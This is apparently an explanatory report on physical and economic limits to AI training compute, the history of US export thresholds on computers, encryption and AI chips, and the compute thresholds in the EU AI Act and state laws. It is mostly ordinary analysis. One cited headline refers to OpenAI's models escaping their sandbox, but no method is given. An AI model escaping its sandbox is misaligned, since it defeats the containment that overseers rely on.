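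The second term matters more in current chips because charging the wires now uses more energy than switching the transistors. Ho and colleagues considered average wire lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each draw.

The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the larger multipliers that 16-bit numbers need, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way giving a range from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

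Much of the 200-fold gain depends on changes that chipmakers don't plan to make. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that by 2037 the distance between neighbouring gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres, voltage would fall only to 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance would not fall. Using those values and 300 wires per operation (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale), the formula gives a ceiling of only about 11 times the H100. Voltage has the strongest effect because the formula squares it, and it has barely fallen since the mid-2000s.

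The ceiling also applies only to digital chips that work with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Ho and colleagues left out reversible circuits, analog and optical computing, and carbon nanotubes. Their ceiling is an engineering limit derived partly from physics, and engineers have passed or worked around this kind of limit more often than any other.

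### Power, chips and data to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. It estimated each constraint separately and concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible, 5,000 times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of the time.

| Constraint | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
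|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power was likely to run short first, followed by chips. Meta had trained its model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger than Meta's would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

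Later estimates are similar or higher. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and developers can build one of that size in about two years.

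Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that the growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown, none of which is a physical limit. At the rate measured since 2020, fivefold a year, developers would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, about ten months sooner than at fourfold.

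Developers can't keep increasing training compute through longer runs for much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of training runs has been growing 1.4-fold a year and could reach a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Beyond a year, developers would probably do better to wait for improved methods than to keep training with old ones.

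### Moving data between chips

A cluster can also become so large that its chips spend much of their time waiting for each other. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates when this would happen. One can picture each multiplication of two tables of numbers as a three-dimensional block. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, but the data chips have to move is proportional to its surface area. If developers divide a cube of work among eight times as many chips, each chip gets an eighth of the arithmetic but still has to move a quarter of the data. At some point, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

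Developers can avoid this by giving the cluster more work to do at once, but the training method restricts how much. Training processes one batch of text at a time and updates the model before starting the next. Larger batches help only up to a certain size, beyond which adding more text improves the model less. Within each batch, each layer of the model also needs the results of the layer before it.

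Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that in a three-month training run on 2024 hardware, chips would start to sit idle above about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. At recent growth rates, developers would reach that size in about three years, around the end of 2027. The best available connections between machines would raise the figure to about 10^30 FLOP. At about 10^31 FLOP, some seven years away, latency alone would take up the whole three months, however many chips the developer had.

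Better connections could extend these limits by at most a factor of 100. Further gains would have to come from the algorithms, through larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. A longer training run would also help. Several quantities in the calculation are adjustable, as in the lens forecasts of 1977, and these forecasters listed them.

### Have graphics processors peaked?

The most pessimistic recent forecast comes from Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on low-precision arithmetic. In a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), he argued that graphics processors reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his view, manufacturers have since relied on features they could add only once, including 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying tables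 of numbers, and faster memory, and these are now used up. He expected better ways of connecting chips within a rack or a data centre to keep bringing gains only until 2026 or 2027.

His physical argument is about memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data across a chip, so memory already takes up most of the chip's area. A manufacturer could add far more arithmetic circuits but couldn't supply them with data. Since he also believes steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he concluded that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

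Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers use current chips inefficiently. According to a summary by his company, Together AI (*Research POV*, 2025), leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the hardware's peak speed, and running a finished model often achieves less than 10%. Fu also argued that developers had barely begun to train with 4-bit numbers, and that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips were in use. The two debated these points in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026).

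The price data count against Dettmers's date of 2018. On Epoch AI's scale, the GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 did in 2023, even after the correction for shorter numbers. That correction is imperfect, because the GB300 is 50% faster than its predecessor at 4-bit arithmetic but about the same speed at 8-bit. Dettmers has a better case for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic alone. Lohn and Musser found that, at cloud prices, the A100 delivered just 5% more 32-bit performance per dollar than the V100 of 2017.

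Fu's reply doesn't show that chips will keep improving. Going from 20% of peak speed to 50% would be a 2.5-fold gain, and reaching 100% would be a fivefold gain. These gains are also one-off, though they would let developers perform more operations for the same money. Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge, but new computing capacity was still growing 2.5-fold a year in late 2026.

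### Supply limits in 2026

The shortages of 2026 are economic limits, because manufacturers know how to make more of the scarce parts but need time and money to build the factories. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor), rather than the supply of processor silicon, limited AI chip production in 2025.

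In November 2026, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Android Authority reported in December 2026 on a forecast by the market researcher IDC, which says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of all available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 as a result. A shortage like this can stop price-performance from improving for a year or two even while the chips get better.

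China faces a tighter supply limit. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The gap has political as well as economic causes, because export controls have kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of the country.

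The more a developer spends on computing hardware, the longer it has to wait for it. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. Developers therefore have to commit ever larger sums before they know whether their previous model has paid for itself.

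Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue indefinitely. The capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training runs grow fivefold. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and the leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so together they could expand at most three- to fivefold by increasing their share. Once runs can't get longer and developers can't increase their share, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

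Funding may be the first limit. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. That timeline is plausible, since another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years if budgets stopped growing and price-performance kept improving 49% a year. Spending is still rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

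### Dates and multiples

The dates for energy efficiency below assume that it keeps doubling every 2.7 years, starting with the H100 in 2022.

| Predicted limit | Room for growth | Approximate date | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and rack improvements run out (Dettmers) | Almost none | 2026–2027 | Engineering |
| Chips start to wait for data (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | 100 times the largest run of 2024 | 2027 | Engineering |
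| Budgets stop growing at the current pace (*Slowdown After 2028*) | Not given | 2029 | Economic |
| Training runs last a full year (Epoch AI) | Not given | 2029 (2026–2036) | Economic |
| Power and chip supply (Epoch AI) | At least 5,000 times Llama 3.1 405B | 2030 or later | Economic |
| Delays make larger three-month runs impossible (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | 100,000 times the largest run of 2024 | 2031 | Engineering |
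| Energy efficiency, with the roadmap's values | 11 times the H100 | 2031 | Engineering |
| Energy efficiency, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 200 times the H100 (40 to 1,000) | 2043 (2037–2049) | Engineering |

Dettmers predicts almost no further gain in hardware price-performance after 2027, while Epoch AI's trend, if it continues, implies a 5- to 13-fold gain between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. The trend is the better guide for the next few years, because cost trends have usually been more reliable than predictions of hard limits. It is a weaker guide to the 2030s, because lowering numerical precision will yield little further gain by then.

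Electricity will eventually slow the fall in the cost of computing, even if chips keep getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year and energy efficiency only 28%, electricity will cost as much as the chips by about 2038. After that, operations per dollar would grow at a yearly rate closer to 28% than 49%, unless electricity became cheaper.

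## How long did earlier legal thresholds on computing power last?

Most of these thresholds lasted between a few months and about five years. From 1991 to 2002 the United States raised its limit on computers exported to countries such as China and Russia seven times, on average every 18 months. Ordinary products had often passed the limit before the government raised it. Export limits on encryption and AI chips did not last much longer.

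### Limits on exported supercomputers

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly, to keep the machines from countries that might use them to develop weapons. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, the two governments defined supercomputers for seven years by a list of about ten named machines, adding new ones that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

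One MTOPS is a million theoretical operations per second. It is close to a million FLOP/s, but it also counts other kinds of arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers. Unlike training compute, it measures speed. The limit of 195 MTOPS was low from the start, since the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer, already had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s.

The table shows the speed above which a US exporter needed a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the later changes. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, and the figures from that year on are for civilian buyers in "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

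| Limit (MTOPS) | Set in | Months until the next | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | June 1991 | 32 | Workstations, soon afterwards |
| 1,500 | February 1994 | 23 | Multiprocessor computers, 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| 7,000 | January 1996 | 42 | Servers with eight Pentium III Xeon chips, 9,000 in 1999 |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | 7 | Servers with four Itanium chips, 21,700 (expected in 2000) |
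| 20,000 | February 2000 | 6 | Four-processor computers, 24,000 (expected in late 2000) |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | 5 | Clusters of small computers, 70,000 by 1999 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 12 | Servers with 32 Itanium chips, 190,000 (one manufacturer by May 2002) |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | 51 | No desktop computer by 2004 |

The limit rose 974-fold in the 127 months from June 1991 to January 2002, doubling about every 13 months. Chips improved more slowly. At the 18-month doubling that the industry quoted at the time, they would have become about 130 times faster over the same period. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer grew at a rate closer to the limit's, doubling about every 15 months between 1993 and 2001. Officials raised the limit faster than chips improved partly because it had started too low, and partly because computers with four or eight processors became common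 in the late 1990s.

Even frequent revisions to the limits did not keep up with new chips for long. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, a statement on the February 2000 increase, IBM's chief executive Lou Gerstner predicted that chips due within months would make the new limits obsolete. The government raised them again that August.

### How officials chose the numbers

Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the limit between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed below which machines cannot be controlled because they are small, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through many dealers. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military application that uncontrollable machines cannot run. If the lower bound rises above the speed needed for every military application, a limit no longer makes sense.

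In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and found groups of military applications starting at about 7,000 and 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended a review at least once a year.

The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996. The study forecast that this limit would be unenforceable within two years, but it stayed in place for three and a half. The forecast may have been too early, since the government did not declare computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable until July 1999, in the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked evidence for calling such computers uncontrollable and had not assessed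 how the countries of concern could use them.

The upper bound was even harder to establish. The White House reported that security agencies had found no definitive line between militarily useful speeds and harmless ones. In *High Performance Computer Export Policy*, Reinsch (1999), the responsible Commerce Department official, told Congress that the United States had built its arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS.

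Officials therefore based the limit mostly on the computers about to go on sale. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, and chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that the president's justification covered only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers up to that speed.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government instead promised in 1999 to review the limits every six months, and the Bureau of Export Administration repeated that promise in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

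### The Power Mac G4

A second, lower threshold caused more trouble. A 1997 law required exporters to give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and officials then had to inspect each one after delivery. The president could raise this threshold, but only after a six-month wait.

Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS on July 1, 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) said the increase would take effect on January 23, 2000. Apple released the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999. Hoydysh (1999), testifying for a coalition of computer makers, rated its 450-megahertz version at 2,775 MTOPS and an IBM home computer at 2,130. The law treated both as high-performance computers until the increase took effect, nearly five months after the G4's release.

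Apple turned this into an advertisement saying that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still repeats the claim. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* points out that the rules also covered civilian goods with possible military uses, and that the increase was already under way when the G4 came out. There was no general ban either. Exporters needed a licence to sell a G4 to a military buyer in Tier 3, but they only had to give notice for most civilian buyers.

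The notices still burdened exporters and inspectors. According to Reinsch, at least one company kept its faster PCs and laptops out of Tier 3 because shops could not wait ten days for each sale. Exporters had sent just over 2,500 notices, and the government had refused nine of the sales, or less than 0.4%. Inspectors had to visit ordinary PCs when they could have been looking into suspicious buyers. Hoydysh complained that the six-month wait was twice as long as the industry's typical product cycle.

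Japan had a similar problem with a threshold based on price. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that anyone taking more than one PlayStation 2 out of the country would need a licence, because the law covered shipments of possible military goods worth more than $472 and each console cost $376. Hong reports on the games site Gamasutra that the trade ministry eased the export procedure after reclassifying the console as a general-purpose product.

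### How clusters undermined the unit

The export limit applied to each machine separately, but buyers could connect many small machines into a cluster. The rated speeds of 25 Power Macs add up to about 70,000 MTOPS. A government advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had already built clusters of that speed from readily available parts. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Hoydysh cited a congressional committee's finding that networking added only about 10% to the cost of the hardware.

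Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would not have helped for long, because a buyer could always add more machines. MTOPS was also a poor measure of useful speed. It depended mainly on the processor's clock rate and did not reflect how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. Those speeds largely determine how well a cluster works. Government, industry and academic experts found in 1997 that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

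Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not provide comparable capabilities, but the State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. How well a cluster can replace a supercomputer depends on the problem, because some calculations divide easily among separate machines and others need constant communication between processors.

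Three reports in 2000 and 2001, including one from the GAO, recommended abandoning MTOPS. Its defenders replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and that everyone knew how to apply it. None of the proposed replacements solved the problem of clusters.

### A limit ahead of the hardware

In January 2002 the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, because it expected ten companies to be selling such servers within months. It had relied on the industry's forecast without checking it. GAO contacted the ten companies and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making the servers by May.

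The new limit lasted 51 months, longer than any other in the table. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The limit was at least 15 times as high, so it did not affect ordinary buyers, but GAO objected that it also let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 30 countries that coordinates export controls, adopted a new unit called Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits. Each processor's count is multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it is not. The United States adopted the unit in April 2006 with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, equal to 2.5 trillion FLOP/s for non-vector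 processors. By late 2018 it had raised the limit to 29 weighted teraflops, which means the limit doubled about every 2.4 years.

### Encryption keys

The US government wanted exported encryption to be weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break, so it restricted the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion.

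In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mainly using idle time on about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 machines.

That month the government began to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, it would take 24 years to make up the difference. But volunteers found a 56-bit key by June 1997, using thousands of computers connected through the internet. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The 24-year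 estimate was too long because it was based only on faster chips, while the attackers also used more machines and designed special ones. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

The cryptographers Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published a better method in 1999, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. It tells users how long a key must be to stay safe until a given year. They assumed that 56 bits had been adequate for commercial use in 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. A key that should last until year y then needs

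56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits.

This adds about three quarters of a bit a year to the key length. Rounded up, the result is 64 bits for 1992, when the export limit was 40, and 70 bits for 2000. For types of encryption where mathematicians keep finding better attacks, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that the attacks become twice as effective every 18 months. They state each assumption separately, so users can replace any they disagree with.

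The US standards agency NIST attaches dates to its recommendations too. Its 2005 guidance accepted 80-bit security until the end of 2010 and 112-bit security until the end of 2030. When 2010 came, NIST allowed some uses of the weaker keys until 2013. A dated schedule can therefore also be extended, but users still had years of warning. The older federal standard for 56-bit encryption had only periodic reviews, and the government did not withdraw it until 2005, seven years after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration.

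Increases in cryptographic key length are easier to schedule than increases in compute thresholds, because a key that is longer than necessary does little harm, while a threshold that rises too fast excludes models it was meant to cover.

### AI chips

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which is the same correction for shorter numbers that Epoch AI uses. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

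Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it because it met only one of the two conditions for restriction. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

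The government revised the rule in October 2023 and dropped the condition on data exchange, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Chips with a score of at least 1,600 also needed one if their performance density, the score divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. A second category covered less dense chips with scores from 2,400 and made licensing somewhat easier. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit with large numbers of small, efficient chips, a problem that clusters had also posed in the 1990s.

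As in 1999, the new rule covered a consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a score of about 5,300. Nvidia replaced it in China with the slightly slower RTX 4090 D.

Nvidia also designed a new data-centre chip, the H20, with a score of 2,368, just below 2,400. That is 15% of the H100's score, but the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the original H100. This makes it useful for running finished models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, citing its memory and connection speeds. In July the government said it would grant them.

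Another rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited the total computing power that many countries could import and would have controlled exports of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration dropped it in May, two days before companies would have had to comply.

In January 2026 the US government ended its policy of refusing nearly all licences to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, with conditions on testing and on the number sold. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, qualifies for this review. Exporters still need a licence, but China can now obtain chips with more than three times the score that triggered the 2022 restrictions.

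The first measure lasted a year, and the second about 18 months before the government added to it. Both were revised mainly because Nvidia designed chips to fit the exact wording and the government changed its mind about what China should be able to buy. Hardware progress explains little of this, since the A100 was already two years old when the first rule appeared.

### What carries over to training compute

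These rules applied to machines, whereas the thresholds in current AI laws apply to the number of operations in a training run. That avoids the problem of clusters, because the count includes every chip a developer uses. It also makes a home computer very unlikely to reach a threshold. At its highest 16-bit speed of about 330 trillion FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 would need nearly 1,000 years to perform 10^25 operations.

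In the 1990s, the price of computing power eventually fell so far that products in ordinary shops exceeded a fixed legal limit. As prices fall, a fixed threshold on training compute starts to apply to developers with ordinary budgets.

Developers can also design models to fit a rule, as Nvidia did with chips. They might stop training just below the threshold, or use more compute when running the model instead. The switch from the A800 to the H20 suggests that a legislature should expect such workarounds within months. It also suggests that adding a second condition can create a loophole if the rule covers only products that meet both.

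Export officials also could not say which military uses a given limit was supposed to prevent, so when computers overtook the limit, officials could choose a new one only by looking at what was on sale. A legislature that states which models it wants to cover can at least check whether its threshold still covers them.

It also matters whether a threshold is set by regulation or by statute. The Commerce Department could raise the licensing limits by regulation, and after July 1999 it did so about twice a year for a while. The 2,000 MTOPS notice requirement, which applied to the Power Mac, came from a statute that imposed a six-month delay on changes.

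## What do today's training-compute thresholds catch and miss?

A threshold of 10^25 operations catches dozens of models, including some from 2023 and 2024 that are less capable than newer models below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 misses some of the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders learned this only on December 4, 2026, when a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that most of the models the company had released that year were below 10^26.

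### The laws and their numbers

| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but a provider can contest the result | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
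| Illinois | Similar framework to California's | Similar framework to California's | Enacted |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 | Large developers only | Proposal |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable. Its provider must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that the model isn't that capable, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one of the most capable.

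California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. Some provisions take effect only in January 2027, according to National Law Review.

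California's law counts the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. It does not list generating synthetic training data, which Recital 111 of the AI Act includes. California's law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to companies that build on someone else's model. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that does a little fine-tuning on another developer's model therefore seems to be exempt, even if the combined total exceeds the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its own training used more than a third of the original model's compute.

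New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members outlined two federal bills in November.

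### Where the numbers came from

The White House set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the largest model on the market, GPT-4, had used about a fifth of that in training. The executive order therefore covered no existing model. It was meant for the next generation, whose developers would have had to report their safety tests to the government.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP two months later to cover models already in use. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest Gemini model of that year took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

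California's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, adopted the White House's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

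SB 53 nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. By the time Newsom signed it in September 2025, models had reached the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released that year, had taken four to five times 10^26 operations each.

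As far as the public record shows, nobody based any of these thresholds on tests of what models could do. Officials looked at the largest existing models and set each threshold above or below the compute used to train them, much as earlier officials had done with exported computers.

The compute thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act are meant to catch the leading models at any given time. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature stated that the law should track "the very most advanced" systems and avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The AI Act similarly defines its target by comparison with the most advanced models.

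### How many models are above the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers. It estimated that only a handful exceeded 10^26. Both numbers must be higher by now, but it is hard to tell by how much because the leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, anyone can estimate its training compute. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, which works out to about 4 × 10^25 operations. For most leading models, outsiders have to rely on hints such as how many chips the company owns, how long training seems to have taken, what the company charges, or how well the model scores on tests. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 operations might really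 have used 5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26.

Estimating training compute from test scores relies on the assumption that equally good models took about the same compute to train, so the estimates are too high for the developers that train most efficiently. This bias has less effect on counts of models above 10^25 FLOP, because many flagship models are probably several times above that threshold.

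The EU can officially count the models that reach its 10^25 threshold, because providers must notify the Commission about them and the Commission must publish a list. California's transparency reports can't be used to count models above its 10^26 threshold, because developers also publish these reports for smaller models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of how much compute a model took to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that people generally overestimate the amount for Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

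McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an essential input, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and at how fast AI is accelerating research.

The article gives no totals for individual models, and outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic has reasons to make the claim, since a reputation for efficient training appeals to investors and supports its proposal for a lower threshold. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and a false statement about training compute would be risky for a company that deals with regulators in California and the EU. The claim also fits an earlier case. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5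 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training.

If McCandlish is right, some duties in California's SB 53 apply to only some of Anthropic's models. "Most" implies that at least one Claude model of 2026 was above the line, which makes Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to models above 10^26. Anthropic could legally release a stronger model without a transparency report if more efficient training kept that model below the line. A developer that kept all its models below the line would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the models were.

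### Would a threshold of 10^25 burden small firms?

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to that number on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 would be a hundred times too low. He also argued that it would burden small companies and independent developers with costs that large laboratories could easily absorb, giving the laboratories an advantage over their competitors.

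Sacks is right that small companies can afford 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at about $7 million in 2024, and if price-performance has kept improving at its recent rate, it would now be closer to $3 million. Many startups raise more than that in their first year or two.

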